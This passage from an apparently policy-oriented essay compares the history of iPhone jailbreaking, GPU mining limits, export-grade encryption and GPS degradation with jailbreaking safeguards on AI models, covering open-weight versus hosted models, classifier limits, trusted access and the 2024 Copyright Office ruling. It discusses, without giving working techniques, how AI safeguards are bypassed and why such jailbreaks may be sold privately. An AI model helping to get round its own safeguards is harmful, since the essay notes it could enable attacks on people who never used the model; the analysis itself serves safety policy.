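Hackers released the first jailbreak for iOS 26 in August, 326 days after Apple's system came out, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). The jailbreak used other flaws and worked only on older phones. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) lists the newest software version that owners of each model could jailbreak that month.

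| iPhone | Newest version with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|
| **8 and X** | iOS 16.7.16 |
| **XS and XR** | iOS 18.7.1 |
| **11 and second-generation SE** | iOS 26.0.1 |
| **12 to 15** | iOS 17.3.1 |
| **16 and 17** | None |

Apple usually prevents owners from going back to an older version of iOS, so the iOS 26 jailbreak was useful only to people who had an old phone and had not updated it for months.

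### Why jailbreaking declined

Stronger security is the most obvious explanation. In 2016, Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, said that a jailbreak needed between five and ten separate flaws. Needing several flaws also makes a jailbreak easier to disable, because Apple has to fix only one of them. If each update had a 20% chance of fixing any given flaw, a jailbreak that used one flaw would have an 80% chance of surviving an update, while one that used seven would have only a 21% chance (0.8⁷).

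But jailbreaks disappeared from public view before they became impossible. In December 2016, when nobody had published a jailbreak for the latest iPhone software, a Vice reporter handed a new iPhone 7 to Luca Todesco, a 19-year-old Italian hacker, who jailbroke it with a few typed commands. He didn't plan to publish his method, which was perhaps worth up to $1 million to companies that buy and sell software flaws. Apple also began paying for reports of flaws and hired some of the best jailbreakers.

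The stronger security partly caused the high prices by making flaws scarcer. But the prices also explain why someone who could still jailbreak an iPhone would keep the method private.

Owners also had less reason to jailbreak over time. In *Out of the Sandbox*, Fang recalls jailbreaking an iPod in Beijing as a child to change its appearance and add features. Many people in China jailbroke their devices to get Chinese-language apps or because they had no credit card that Apple would accept. Fang stopped in 2014, when public jailbreaks were still common, because Apple had built in many of the features he wanted. Jay Freeman, who created Cydia, told Vice that jailbreaking once gave people "killer features" but now gave them "a small minor modification".

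Checkm8 offers a rough way to compare these explanations. It gave jailbreakers a free method that Apple couldn't patch, so if security and prices had been the only obstacles, jailbreaking should have become popular again. But just before iOS 26 came out, a writer who had jailbroken his devices for 15 years declared the practice dead in iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*. He was too pessimistic about new jailbreaks, but right that most people had lost interest. Checkm8 required a computer at every restart, which probably put some owners off, so the lack of a revival suggests that official features mattered a lot but doesn't prove that they mattered most.

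The causes also reinforced one another. Freeman described a "death spiral" in which fewer users attracted fewer developers, who made fewer interesting programs, which gave people less reason to jailbreak.

An AI company can follow part of Apple's example. Trusted access and narrower classifiers give defenders and scientists an official way to get what they might otherwise seek through a jailbreak. But no company will officially help people attack hospitals. As a company satisfies its legitimate customers, the people still looking for jailbreaks will increasingly be the ones it most wants to stop.

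High prices could also lead people to keep AI jailbreaks secret. While public iPhone jailbreaks were becoming rare, researchers found a private one that government hackers had built to spy on people. A jailbreak that unlocked a strong model's hacking abilities would be valuable too, and whoever found it might sell it privately. So a lack of public jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist.

### Graphics cards, web browsers and satellites

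In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many of Nvidia's video game graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any. Mining means earning cryptocurrency by doing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 to detect mining for the currency Ethereum and do it at about half speed. It also sold separate cards for miners.

The limit started to fail within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that removed it on some machines. In August 2021, a mining program recovered about 70% of the normal speed on newer limited cards, and by May 2022 another program, from NiceHash, had recovered all of it. Miners could download these programs and pay only the usual mining fees. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so Nvidia had needed the limit for only about a year and a half.

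Export-grade encryption did harm for much longer. In the 1990s, the US government generally let companies export only weak encryption so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States, but its export version normally used 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one message in eight days by trying keys on about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

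Foreign users could also unlock the browser. Every copy of the later export versions included strong encryption but used it only with approved banks, an early form of trusted access. A free Australian program called Fortify turned it on for other websites.

The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many programs kept the weak option to stay compatible with old software. In 2015, researchers revealed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could trick modern browsers and websites into using it. With FREAK, an attacker could break a website's weak key using about $100 of rented computing. Around a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first, including some run by the US government, so a limit aimed at foreigners was endangering Americans 15 years after the government stopped requiring it.

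The US military built a limit into the satellites of GPS, its navigation system, to keep enemies from using its full accuracy. The satellites added changing errors to the civilian signal, which could throw off a user's position by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers used secret keys to remove the errors.

Civilians got around this without breaking the keys. An engineer could put a receiver at a precisely known location, measure the errors in the signals, and broadcast corrections by radio. A ship nearby received nearly the same errors, so it could subtract them to find its position to within a few metres. The ship's owner needed extra equipment, which typically cost a few hundred dollars. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these correction stations, so one part of the government was paying to undo a limit imposed by another. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in May 2000,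 by which time the military could block GPS signals in a particular region instead.

Like iPhones, Nvidia's cards and Netscape's browsers were in users' possession and already contained the abilities their makers had restricted, and somebody eventually unlocked all three for almost nothing. Nobody unlocked the GPS satellites, which the military controlled throughout. The limit on GPS accuracy still failed because users could get the missing accuracy from another source, much as an attacker might combine a hosted model with an open-weight one.

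### Private attempts and central repairs

People who want to jailbreak an iPhone can buy one, disconnect it from the internet and try as often as they like. People who download a model's weights have the same freedom and two further advantages.

First, Apple's updates gave iPhone owners a reason to give up a jailbreak. Each update brought new features and security fixes, which owners missed if they refused it to keep their jailbreak. A downloaded model keeps working just as well without updates.

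Second, each iPhone needs its own jailbreak. A tool like JailbreakMe made this easy, but every owner still had to run it on a suitable phone, and a flaw like checkm8 disappears as people replace their devices. Once somebody publishes an unlocked copy of a model, it will run on next year's computers as well as today's. So a limit in an open-weight model is weaker than Apple's locks were even in 2007.

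With a hosted model, the company can change the safeguards for everyone at once. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, no Fable 5 customer could keep the old one. Apple's fixes reached only the phones whose owners installed them, and jailbreakers avoided installing them. Anthropic also monitors its customers, while Apple often couldn't tell that a phone was jailbroken.

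These advantages help explain why Fable 5's safeguards held up as well as they did under testing. But a hosted model is more exposed than a phone in one respect. Using checkm8 requires the phone and a cable, while a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may work for anyone with an account, from anywhere, until the company notices.

### Signatures and meanings

When an iPhone starts, it checks that each part of its software carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It also checks the signatures of apps. These checks have exact answers, and the phone doesn't need to work out what a program is for. A jailbreak exploits a mistake in the code that carries out or protects the checks. Apple can stop that jailbreak by correcting the mistake.

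A model's safeguards have to classify requests by their meaning instead. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which considered whether copyright law covers AI safeguards, cites one test of an early filter that blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. In another test, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of content related to phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, even though nobody was trying to evade the filters. Current classifiers are much better, but after a company blocks one jailbreak, similar ones may still work.

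Apple also had to make such judgements, but it made them before signing an app. Its reviewers were often inconsistent. Cheng mentions an app based on the cartoon *South Park* that Apple rejected for profanity while selling the uncensored film in its own store. Developers complained about arbitrary decisions, as Fable's users do now. But Apple's reviewers had days to examine an app, and the phone then only had to check the signature, whereas a classifier has to judge every new request within seconds.

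Trusted access brings AI services closer to Apple's method. Staff decide in advance whether a person or organisation may use the full version, and the service then only has to check whether an account is on the approved list. That check can be exact even if the staff's decision was wrong.

### Who gets hurt

Most of the risk from jailbreaking a phone falls on its owner, who may lose the warranty, damage the software or let in malicious programs. Vice reports that hackers in China stole hundreds of thousands of passwords from jailbroken phones. Other people can be harmed too, because the flaws that a jailbreak exploits also exist in phones whose owners never wanted one. Two former Apple employees told Vice that hackers had adapted a version of JailbreakMe to attack iPhone users.

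Even so, Apple prospered while perhaps a tenth of its customers jailbroke their phones. An AI company couldn't accept that rate for a limit on dangerous abilities. Suppose a million people buy a product, a tenth of them unlock it, and one in 10,000 of the people who unlock it wants to harm strangers. Those ten people could install unapproved apps if the product were a phone, but if it were a model that is very good at cyberattacks, each of them could damage many computers belonging to people who have never used the model.

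This difference also weakens the moral case for jailbreaking AI. The EFF argued in 2012 that people who buy a computer should be able to install any program on it, and that Apple should offer a simple setting that turns off its restrictions. That argument is strong when the buyer owns the machine and bears most of the risk. It applies reasonably well to a downloaded model that its maker has limited only to protect sales. It is much weaker for a limit that protects other people, and Fable's customers also don't own the machines that run it.

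### Copyright law and terms of service

In the 2024 round of copyright exemptions, researchers asked for permission to bypass AI safeguards so they could test whether models were trustworthy. NTIA, which advises the US government on telecommunications policy, supported the idea. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

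The Office decided that the researchers hadn't shown they needed an exemption from Section 1201, which bans getting round access controls, because it probably didn't forbid what they were doing. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an Office official as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Office did not conclude that the research was wrong.

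To violate that section, someone has to bypass a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A password normally counts as such a measure because a user has to supply it to get in. The Office found that refusal training and filters don't work this way, because a user can get answers with an almost unlimited number of ordinary prompts. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same filters as any other prompt, so it doesn't switch them off. The Office called jailbreaking an AI model "not analogous" to jailbreaking a phone, which gives the owner access to the operating system itself.

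It similarly concluded that refusal training is unlikely to count as an effective access control, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Opening a new account after a ban doesn't normally break this law either, because the user still logs in with a valid password.

The company can still punish all of this under its terms of service. The Office describes a researcher who reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted pictures, and was then banned. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney closed those too and kept his subscription fees. A copyright exemption wouldn't have helped him, since it can't force a company to keep a customer. Researchers who use downloadable models don't have this problem, which the Office cites as a reason so much independent testing has used Meta's models.

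The decision rested on the evidence the researchers had submitted, and a court could disagree with it. It also left open whether copyright protects AI models at all. Breaking into a login system could still violate section 1201, and using a jailbroken model to commit a crime is still illegal. The Office is now taking comments on ten groups of proposed exemptions for the next round. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

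Phone owners needed an exemption to jailbreak their phones legally, but Apple never sued them and couldn't take the phones away. A company that hosts an AI model can cut off users the same day they jailbreak it, even though they may not need an exemption.

### The AI product most like an iPhone

The iPhone comparison would hold best for a model that a company installs on the customer's own device, keeps updating, and limits mainly to protect its sales. Apple's experience is encouraging for such a company. Hackers broke Apple's locks within weeks and kept breaking them for years, but its business grew anyway, because most customers found jailbreaking too much trouble and later saw little point in it.

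An ordinary open-weight model is like an iPhone with a flaw that can't be fixed and no successor to replace it. Apple's experience gives no reason to rely on limits in such a model to keep users from unlocking a dangerous ability.

Of the limited AI products, Fable 5 is the least like the iPhone. Anthropic has much more control over it than Apple had over its phones. Anthropic also needs that control more, because it has to stop a few dangerous users, while Apple only had to discourage most of its customers from jailbreaking.
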